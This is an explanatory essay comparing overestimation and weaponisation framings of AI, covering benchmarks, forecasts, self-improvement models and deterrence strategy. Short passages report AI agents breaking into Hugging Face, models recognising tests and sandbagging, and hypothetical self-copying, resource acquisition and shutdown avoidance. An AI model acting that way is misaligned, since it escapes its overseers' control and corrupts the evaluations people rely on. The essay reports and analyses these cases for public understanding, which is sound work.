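# Overestimation and weaponisation framings of AI capabilities, and the evidence for each

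## The two framings and what each would have to show

Public debate about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do largely follows two framings. The overestimation framing is the claim that AI systems can do less now, or will be able to do less soon, than their makers, the press or those who warn about them say. The weaponisation framing is the claim that AI is, or will become, a weapon that defenders cannot stop, whether people use it or it acts by itself. Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and software. Each framing combines several claims, and evidence that settles one often leaves the others unresolved.

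*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) divides the debate differently, separating stories that give machines humanlike or superhuman faculties from stories about the narrower systems that exist. The weaponisation framing includes both kinds, and readers meet warnings about a fraudster with an existing chatbot under the same headline as warnings about a hypothetical superhuman machine that escapes its makers.

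### Where the framings come from

Complaints that AI researchers overstate what their programs can do go back at least to Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). McDermott, an AI researcher who admitted to the habits he criticised, attacked "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. Someone who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a commentary under the same title, picks out another of his targets, the researcher who lists the faults of a program's first version and then behaves as if the second version already existed.

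Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks, the fixed, scored sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. When programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, journalists wrote headlines saying that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language, although the test covered a much narrower skill than its name implies.

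An early case of the weaponisation framing came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator named GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and OpenAI published only a version with 124 million. In May it recast the refusal as a "staged release" and put out a version with 355 million parameters, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) had reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

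In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them in the form of warnings. Someone who warns that an advertising system can control voters, for instance, accepts the advertiser's boast that the system can control people. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the word to predictions of AI catastrophe.

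The same year, Bowman (2021) warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* about the reverse error, underclaiming, which means stating less about a system's abilities than the evidence supports. He showed how careful academics can underclaim through their citations. One of his cases is a 2017 experiment that fooled reading-comprehension programs by altering the test passages. On the harder version of the altered test, the best program of 2017 scored 39 out of 100, and a program from 2019 scored 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also drew a random sample of ten papers on the workings of language models from a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model newer than the summer of 2019. Readers of such papers end up comparing the newest successes with failures from several years earlier.

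Bowman's practical worry was that the operator of a system that plainly works for its purpose would stop trusting critics who said it understands nothing, and would then ignore them when they correctly pointed out that it harms people.

Both framings took their present form in spring 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a world in which rival states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control.

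### The claims inside the overestimation framing

The simplest overestimation claim is that current systems fail at what their promoters say they do. It is strongest when it is about whether a particular product does a particular job, rather than whether machines can think. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) offers a workable test. A performance claim counts as hype unless rigorous theory or a well-designed experiment supports it. The experiment must be reproducible, and its result must hold outside the original setting. The description must also match what the researchers measured, so a high score on a multiple-choice exam should not be described as "language understanding".

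Critics need to be equally precise. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus reproduces a list he made in the summer of 2025 of things language models could not do reliably: tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess. The list describes the models of that summer, and repeating it about later models without testing them would be exactly the kind of underclaiming Bowman describes.

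A subtler claim is that the test scores are accurate but do not carry over to real work. Thais gives the example of a diagnostic program that learns from one hospital's images and may then fail at another hospital. Narayanan argues in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology* that tests of a model do not show whether a commercial product built on it is useful. Only observation of people at work can refute this claim, because it already predicts that benchmark scores will rise without much effect.

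The best support for the claim that progress will stall is historical. Mitchell recounts how the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected a primitive neural network to lead to a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious, and how Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. She also cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any advance on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother compared it to calling the first monkey up a tree progress towards the moon. A record of bad forecasts is a reason to distrust forecasters, but it is weak evidence of where any particular method will stop. Marcus finds predictions of human-level AI within two or three years absurd, but he adds that even ten or twenty years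 would leave little time to prepare.

Finally, some critics hold that talk of danger is itself advertising. Marcus calls the warnings "essentially free publicity" for the companies. This is a claim about motives and effects, so it can be true even if the danger is real.

### The claims inside the weaponisation framing

Schneier sorted the people who sound alarms about AI into three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), and his categories still separate the main versions of this framing.

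One fear is that terrorists and criminals will have free access to technologies of mass destruction. The strongest argument for it is that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one, and AI makes each attempt easier. But the claim that attackers gain an *unbeatable* advantage compares them with defenders, so it needs evidence about both. A model that can find a weakness in a program for a thief can also find it for the program's owner. Supporters of the claim have to show that attackers stay ahead after defenders have adopted the same tools.

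Another fear is that one state will gain a decisive advantage. This is usually described as a race between the United States and China. For that to happen, a lead in model quality would have to be large and yield actual military power, and rivals would have to be unable to copy, steal or wreck the lead. Schneier doubts that any country can win a monopoly, because the research is international. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known text on this side, treats a bid for monopoly as a real danger but expects rivals to be able to disrupt it.

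In the most frightening version, AI acts beyond anyone's control. Supporting this claim requires evidence that a system did something its operators had forbidden or never intended, and that they could not stop it. People often conflate the two, but evidence of only the first would show an accident, perhaps a grave one. Schneier relays a response from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects such dangers to build up slowly enough for people to change course. Brooks's response is also a forecast and requires evidence just as much.

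### Why the framings are not opposites

Someone can reject one framing without accepting the other. How much harm a system can do depends on both its abilities and what people let it control, so an incompetent system can kill people if it controls something where mistakes are dangerous.

Heidy Khlaaf, who works on the safety of critical systems at the AI Now Institute, argues that language models fall far short of the reliability that defence engineering has long required. She sees little practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a system that only recommends targets, because the person who approves the recommendations tends to defer to the machine. By that reasoning, a model too unreliable to fire a weapon alone is also too unreliable to advise the person who fires it. She told PBS that, given their accuracy, such systems should be nowhere near targeting. In August 2026 she told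 Democracy Now! that the Israeli army had used language models to translate intercepted Arabic when deciding whom to put on a target list. A mistranslation there could get someone killed without the model having any superhuman ability.

Marcus argues that exaggerated warnings persuaded governments that AI was vital to national survival, that governments then wanted it for war, and that because AI is unreliable, it may cause wars to escalate by accident. On this account, the weaponisation framing helps to produce a danger, though not the one it describes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that AI developers replace established safety methods with ill-defined ones, which speeds up military adoption and lowers the safety threshold. It calls this "safety revisionism". Neither text by itself proves that warnings caused any particular purchase or strike.

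Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view. They accept that AI may transform society but deny that it must escape control. In a passage from their essay quoted on the blog ayjay, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A single scale from "hype" to "doom" therefore has no place for critics who think AI is too weak to trust with a weapon, or for those who think it is powerful but containable.

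### From a test result to an unstoppable weapon

Between a laboratory score and the strongest form of the weaponisation claim lie four steps:

1. A model does the task in a test.
2. It helps a real person do the task. Researchers call the gain uplift: how much better people do with AI than with the next best help, such as a web search.
3. Somebody uses it for that purpose in the world.
4. Defenders cannot respond.

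Each step brings in obstacles that the one before left out, so evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. In a test, the model usually gets a well-defined problem. A person using the model has to find the problem, notice the model's mistakes and do whatever the model cannot, which in biology may mean months of laboratory work. Use in the world also requires a motive, money and a willingness to risk arrest, while defenders patch software, close accounts and change their habits. Tests can also miss weaknesses in the weapon itself. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* draws on the experience of driverless cars to argue that military AI tested only in simulation may have faults that first appear on the battlefield.

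The evidence on GPT-2 supported the first step but not the next two. OpenAI's samples established the first, that the model could write a page of coherent text. On the second, Solaiman and colleagues judged that the model still needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing template messages consistently. For the third, they monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people with little technical understanding discussing misuse, but no sign of anyone writing the code for it. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the model's announcement. The question of whether defenders could cope hardly arose.

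This counts against the claim that amateurs were about to flood the internet with GPT-2's output in 2019. It provides little evidence about governments and skilled criminal groups, which the team admitted it could not observe well, and none about later models.

A failure at one step refutes only the claims that need that step. If a careful trial found that novices gain nothing from AI when they try to make a pathogen, that would greatly weaken the case for fearing lone amateurs. It would not weaken the case for fearing hostile states, which employ experts, or AI systems that act by themselves. The same applies to the overestimation framing. If a model passes a hard test, that refutes critics who said it could not pass, but not those who said passing would change little outside the laboratory.

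### Denominators

Every step requires counting, and the number most often missing is the denominator, the number of attempts, systems or events from which a reported success, failure or incident was picked.

Suppose a company announces that its model broke into ten practice networks. The announcement is true whether the model made 20 attempts and succeeded half the time or made 1,000 and succeeded once in a hundred. Even the lower rate doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because that depends on who suffers when it fails. An attacker who loses nothing by failing and can make 100 independent attempts at a 1 per cent success rate has about a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once, but no hospital would buy software that works one time in a hundred. Like the company, a critic who posts ten absurd answers from a chatbot has left out the total number of attempts.

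OpenAI was fairly open about selecting samples when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. It disclosed in a footnote that staff had chosen the published samples by hand, and it wrote in the main text that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and could do poorly on technical ones. Readers who saw only the samples could not have known that rate.

Selection can work just as strongly in the other direction. Bowman describes researchers building test sets from only the questions a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on the test however able it is, and models that resemble it will do badly too. Because annotators often disagree about the right answer, researchers could even build a test this way on which a careful human scores zero.

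The denominator is even harder to find for real-world incidents. To interpret a count of attacks in which criminals used AI, we would also need to know how many attempts failed, how many attacks would have succeeded without AI, and how many intrusions defenders stopped with AI's help. Victims and criminals have little reason to report most of these cases.

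## Theoretical arguments and forecasts

Some arguments about AI rest on how the systems work, how technologies spread or how rival states behave, rather than on counts of attempts or incidents. Most still imply predictions, and enough time has passed to check several of them.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known theoretical argument for the overestimation framing in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argued that a language model strings words together according to how similar strings combined in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they expect fluent text to come from somebody who meant it.

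Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns harm, such as the prejudices that language models absorb from unfiltered web pages. The paper also argues that language models could be weaponised. A propagandist who does not care whether a text is true could use one to fill forums with recruiting material for extremists, and the model would not need to understand the text.

The sharpest prediction of this kind came a year earlier. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It might learn to imitate their small talk, but it could not give useful advice when one of them asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks. In an appendix, they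 reported that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that any pure language model would also fail.

The prediction about sums failed within the year. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, added two-digit numbers almost without error. By November 2026, Mother Jones was calling the best models superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. It also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. An employee's claim is weaker evidence than a checked proof, but the prediction had already failed with GPT-3.

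Defenders of the argument can point out that developers no longer train models on text alone, but also use reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that runs, which arguably connects words to something outside them. This defence does not work for GPT-3, which learned only from text. It also means that the argument does not apply to the systems people now argue over.

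Another defence of the parrot argument drops its prediction about what models can do but keeps its conclusion that a model does not mean anything by its output, even when it proves theorems. This claim is compatible with any result, so it cannot be refuted and cannot help anyone judge what a model can do, as a product or as a weapon. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) draw a more practical lesson from the critics of large models. They argue that size is a poor guide to what a system can do in a particular setting and to the harm it can enable.

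### Slow adoption and limited power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They argue that adoption is slow, that capability is different from power, and that defenders as well as attackers gain from AI. These arguments do not depend on the models being weak.

Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the products firms build on it, people's early use of those products, and the eventual changes in how they work. For example, language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Software tailored closely to each user would come last. The usual precedent is electric motors. Factories that replaced steam engines with them gained little for decades, until owners rebuilt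 the factories around the motors.

Power in this argument means the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on money, access and permission as well as intelligence. A model capable of running a power station cannot affect one it isn't connected to. People decide how much control to give AI systems, and insurers, regulators and employers all have reasons to go slowly.

AI systems can also gain power without permission. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. People may also give a system a lot of power once it is useful to them. According to Mother Jones, many OpenAI employees now use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day in their work.

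Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to apply the framework to newer systems. *At a glance* lists their June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August reporting that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

The most detailed update is Narayanan's note on an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research work Claude carries out. Many readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that even an automated process need not produce faster progress. He cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many companies have since roughly reached that level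 of AI use, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need programmers, and whether users are better off remains unclear.

He argues that people can hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He therefore expects no sudden break even if AI comes to do every task in most cognitive jobs.

This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and there is already some evidence against it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at very roughly twice the earlier rate, mostly because of help from AI. If that is right, delegation did lead to faster progress at one company. People were still doing part of the work, so the estimate does not affect his claim about a human bottleneck.

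The broader thesis is harder to test because "slow" has no agreed numerical definition. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to their holders. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which may be right but is not evidence against the thesis.

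### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

The claim that AI also helps defenders is the most directly relevant to whether AI is a weapon nobody can stop, and simple arithmetic shows when that claim holds.

Suppose an attacker and a program's owner search for a flaw in the program with equally good tools, and each independently finds it with probability p. The chance that only the attacker finds it is p(1 − p). This falls from 25 per cent when p is 0.5 to 9 per cent when p is 0.9, so over that range, better tools for both sides help the owner.

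The formula also gives 9 per cent when p is 0.1, because the attacker then rarely finds anything. So if both sides start with poor tools and improve together, the danger rises until p = 0.5 and then falls. An observer would conclude that AI favours attackers if they saw only the rise, or defenders if they saw only the fall.

Slow patching changes the result because, when both sides find the flaw, the owner is safe only if the repair arrives before the attack. If s is the share of these jointly found flaws that the attacker can use before the owner fixes them, the attacker's total chance of having a usable flaw is p(1 − p) + sp². The table shows the results when s is one half.

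| Chance that each side finds the flaw | Only the attacker finds it | Both find it | Attacker can use it, if half the jointly found flaws go unpatched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 81% | 49.5% |

The danger never falls in the last column. When s is one half or more, better tools for both sides help the attacker at every level of p, because the owner's discoveries come too late to matter. This may well be true of home routers and old hospital equipment, which their owners seldom update, but it probably isn't true of a web service that its operator can repair in an hour.

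The calculation also assumes that the two searches are independent. If the attacker and the owner use the same model, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the attacker will find fewer flaws that the owner has missed. This benefits an owner who patches quickly.

Shared blind spots help an attacker when many defenders rely on one model and the attacker uses something else. If three defenders each have a 90 per cent chance of finding a given flaw (p = 0.9), all three will miss it one time in a thousand if they search independently, but one time in ten if their blind spots are identical. An attacker with the same success rate and independent blind spots then has a 9 per cent chance of being the only one to find the flaw, instead of 0.09 per cent.

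Most programs have more than one flaw, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has ten independent flaws, each side has an independent chance p of finding each one, and defenders promptly patch those they find. The chance that the attacker alone finds at least one is 94 per cent when p is 0.5 and still 61 per cent when p is 0.9. This is a serious advantage, but owners can reduce it by searching first. They can examine a program before releasing it, and AI developers can give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

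### The feedback argument

The strongest versions of the weaponisation framing assume that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can respond. I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in 1965, when he wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Whether one follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let A be an AI system's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

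dA/dt = cA^r

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate climbs as A climbs and growth runs away. The table gives the time each doubling takes when A starts at 1 and c is 1.

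| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation makes A infinite at time 1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must break down before then. The two sides disagree partly about the value of r and partly about how far growth would get before something stopped it.

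Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same logic to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. In their model, the counterpart of r is the sum of two effects. The first is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, which has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because good ideas get harder to find. The second is the AI feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. If the sum exceeds 1, progress speeds up even with no additional researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

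To estimate the loop's present strength, they rearrange the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they set this factor at 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability comes to about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.
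- The effect of capability on research is the increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. Almost no direct evidence exists on this factor.

The third factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means an extra ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that period had not shown convincingly that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain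 itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The margin depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The return to research is based on a 2024 estimate of threefold a year, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold, which covers every stage of building a model. Using the tenfold figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Other data suggest a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than assumed, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold rises.

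In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also concludes that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but he thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The gap between these estimates shows that the available data only weakly constrain r.

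Even if r rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose that training a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some processes also have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which start fast and then stall. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have the same effect.

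They also separate narrow capabilities, those useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, especially since machines learn most easily where a program can check the answer. This distinction supports the weaponisation framing for some uses and weakens it for others. Software flaws are easy to verify once found, so progress in finding them could well speed up along with research on algorithms, while progress in laboratory biology or running a military campaign lagged behind.

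AI could become very powerful without a self-sustaining loop. Naam himself expects very rapid progress. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, takes no position on whether there will be an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

Much of the disagreement over policy is about who controls the process of using AI to improve AI. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion, in which AI is an important input into making better AI, from letting AI develop its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Ball calls removing that oversight a bad idea that governments should prohibit everywhere, but he thinks fear of it is leading people to treat any use of AI in AI research as sinister. Narayanan is much more sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but he also thinks human control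 could fail at the point where people are no longer involved in the process. He considers this a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training.

### The strategic argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the feedback argument to international politics. If one state could set off a runaway loop, it might gain power over every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. In either case, its rivals would have reason to stop it. They could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Any state seriously seeking a monopoly would expect this, so none could count on succeeding. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They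 add that states should keep advanced chips and the files that contain trained models away from terrorists, much as they guard the material for nuclear bombs.

The danger of a monopoly bid would depend heavily on r. In an example with c again set to 1, a follower is on the same growth path as the leader but 0.1 time units behind. If r is 1, the leader stays about 11 per cent ahead. If r is below 1, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks. If r is 2, the leader is 11 per cent ahead when the follower starts, twice as capable at time 0.9 and 11 times as capable at time 0.99. A short lead therefore becomes decisive only if r stays above 1 for a good while. Cunningham and colleagues list sudden gaps in power between firms and states among the likely effects of an acceleration.

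The leads observed so far have been short. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a runaway loop that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its leading company three to nine months ahead of the others. In early 2026 they estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) also overestimated the lead, expecting openly available models to fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) marks this as the series' one clear miss, and one that affects its geopolitical argument. A monopoly is hard to keep when anyone can download a nearly equal model.

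Deterrence is difficult because rivals have to know when to act. Satellites can spot a reactor or missile silo under construction, but outsiders can see much less of a loop that runs on better algorithms inside existing data centres. Even METR's researchers, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and it might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that deterrence needs only the fear of sabotage, and that spies and hackers can learn things satellites cannot. Both points have some force, but a state could still strike in error.

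Export controls on chips have also had gaps. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese firms trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. They add that many military uses need far less than a frontier model and run on small systems with modest hardware. Chip controls may still slow a runaway loop if it needs enormous computing power, but they do little against weapons that run on such small systems.

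In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark describes a paper from the research organisation RAND that starts from the same uncertainty but reaches a less dramatic conclusion. RAND argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown.

### Can evidence change anyone's mind?

Warnings of extinction, such as those that company insiders gave in September 2026, are forecasts that nobody can check in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people who disagreed about the danger what they could observe sooner that would narrow their disagreement.

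*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 22 people. Those worried about AI were experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for the sceptics. The two groups then discussed their reasons and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their estimates the most.

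Neither side moved far towards the other. One of the best short-term cruxes they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point out of 20. That figure is an average over possible answers, so an alarming result that might change sceptics' minds a great deal contributes little to it if they think that result is very unlikely.

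The two groups disagreed partly about timing, because the sceptics also saw a large danger but expected it to take much longer to arrive. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a collapse in population, very low wellbeing or extinction.

With only 22 participants, these percentages are weak evidence of what experts in general think. It is more telling that well-informed people's estimates still differed by more than a hundredfold after they had argued at length in good faith.

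### How the forecasts have done

Shorter forecasts are easier to score, and cautious panels have done badly at predicting AI benchmark results. In 2022 the same institute asked superforecasters and experts to predict results on four tests of AI. When it scored the answers in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6 per cent. They had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 and 8.6 per cent respectively. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The sceptics in the project on disagreement were mainly superforecasters, so that group's record on the speed of progress gives some reason to discount their confidence. It gives little reason to prefer a 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe to one of 0.12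 per cent, because an AI can do well on such tests without being dangerous.

Later forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 per cent. They predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

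On the worried side, *AI 2027* has the best-documented record, because the people who wrote it have graded it item by item. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable items at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The results vary a good deal:

| Item | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
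| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Faster by the end of 2025 | About where the team had first put the start of the scenario |

The team had revised down its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so part of the shortfall in the last row comes from a wrong starting point and not from slow progress afterwards. Similarly, the length of coding task that models can complete grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, but that curve contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's own model.

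The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent. The team averaged by category, which produced 58 to 66 per cent. Choosing the less flattering method counts in its favour, since people who grade their own work deserve some suspicion. The team also judged that events were mostly keeping pace with its qualitative predictions, which are harder for outsiders to check. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the runaway phase would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing and staff slowed as the team expected.

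In November 2026 the same group reversed direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to infer that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They support this date with several extrapolations, but some of these also use figures from Anthropic, so the agreement between the extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems.

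According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), several other prominent commentators also changed their forecast dates after METR's report. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained about similar shifts in 2025, when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 led readers to their own essay. They asked how good the evidence for someone's view of where AI is heading had been if one product could change it. The same question applies to people who changed their dates because of one heavily redacted report about one company. Mowshowitz, who found the result unsurprising, argues instead that anyone who needed to make a large change had been too cautious before.

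In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters who are worried about AI are extrapolating from the wrong measure. He compares *AI 2027* with OpenAI's figures on the length of research tasks that its models complete inside the company. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Naam blames the tests behind such forecasts, which need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Such tasks tend to be tidier than the work people actually do.

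## Benchmarks and other tests of models

Naam's complaint about tidy tasks concerns only one of the choices that affect a capability score. Testers also choose the software around the model, the number of attempts, the marking rule and how to average the marks. Any of these choices can make the score overstate or understate what the model can do.

### How a score is made

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that several forecasters used, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. It works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Hidden tests then check that the model's change fixes the fault and that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage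 of tasks solved.

Errors can enter at each step:

| Step | What can inflate the score | What can depress it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The model saw the answers in training | Some tasks are faulty, so good answers fail |
| Harness | It does part of the work for the model | It offers poor tools or too little memory |
| Attempts | The tester reports the best of several | The tester allows one where users could retry |
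| Scoring | Lax tests, or a model that cheats | Tests that demand one particular wording or method |
| Average | Easy tasks dominate | Hard tasks dominate |

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into the harness, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts. When it is weak, the model scores lower than it could.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Signs of this recognition sometimes appear in a model's written reasoning. While working on one SWE-bench task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This shows that the set-up was recognisable, though not that the model would have acted differently elsewhere.

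Even a flawless test has random error. If a model solves 80 per cent of 500 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a two-point lead on such a test is by itself weak evidence that the leading model is better.

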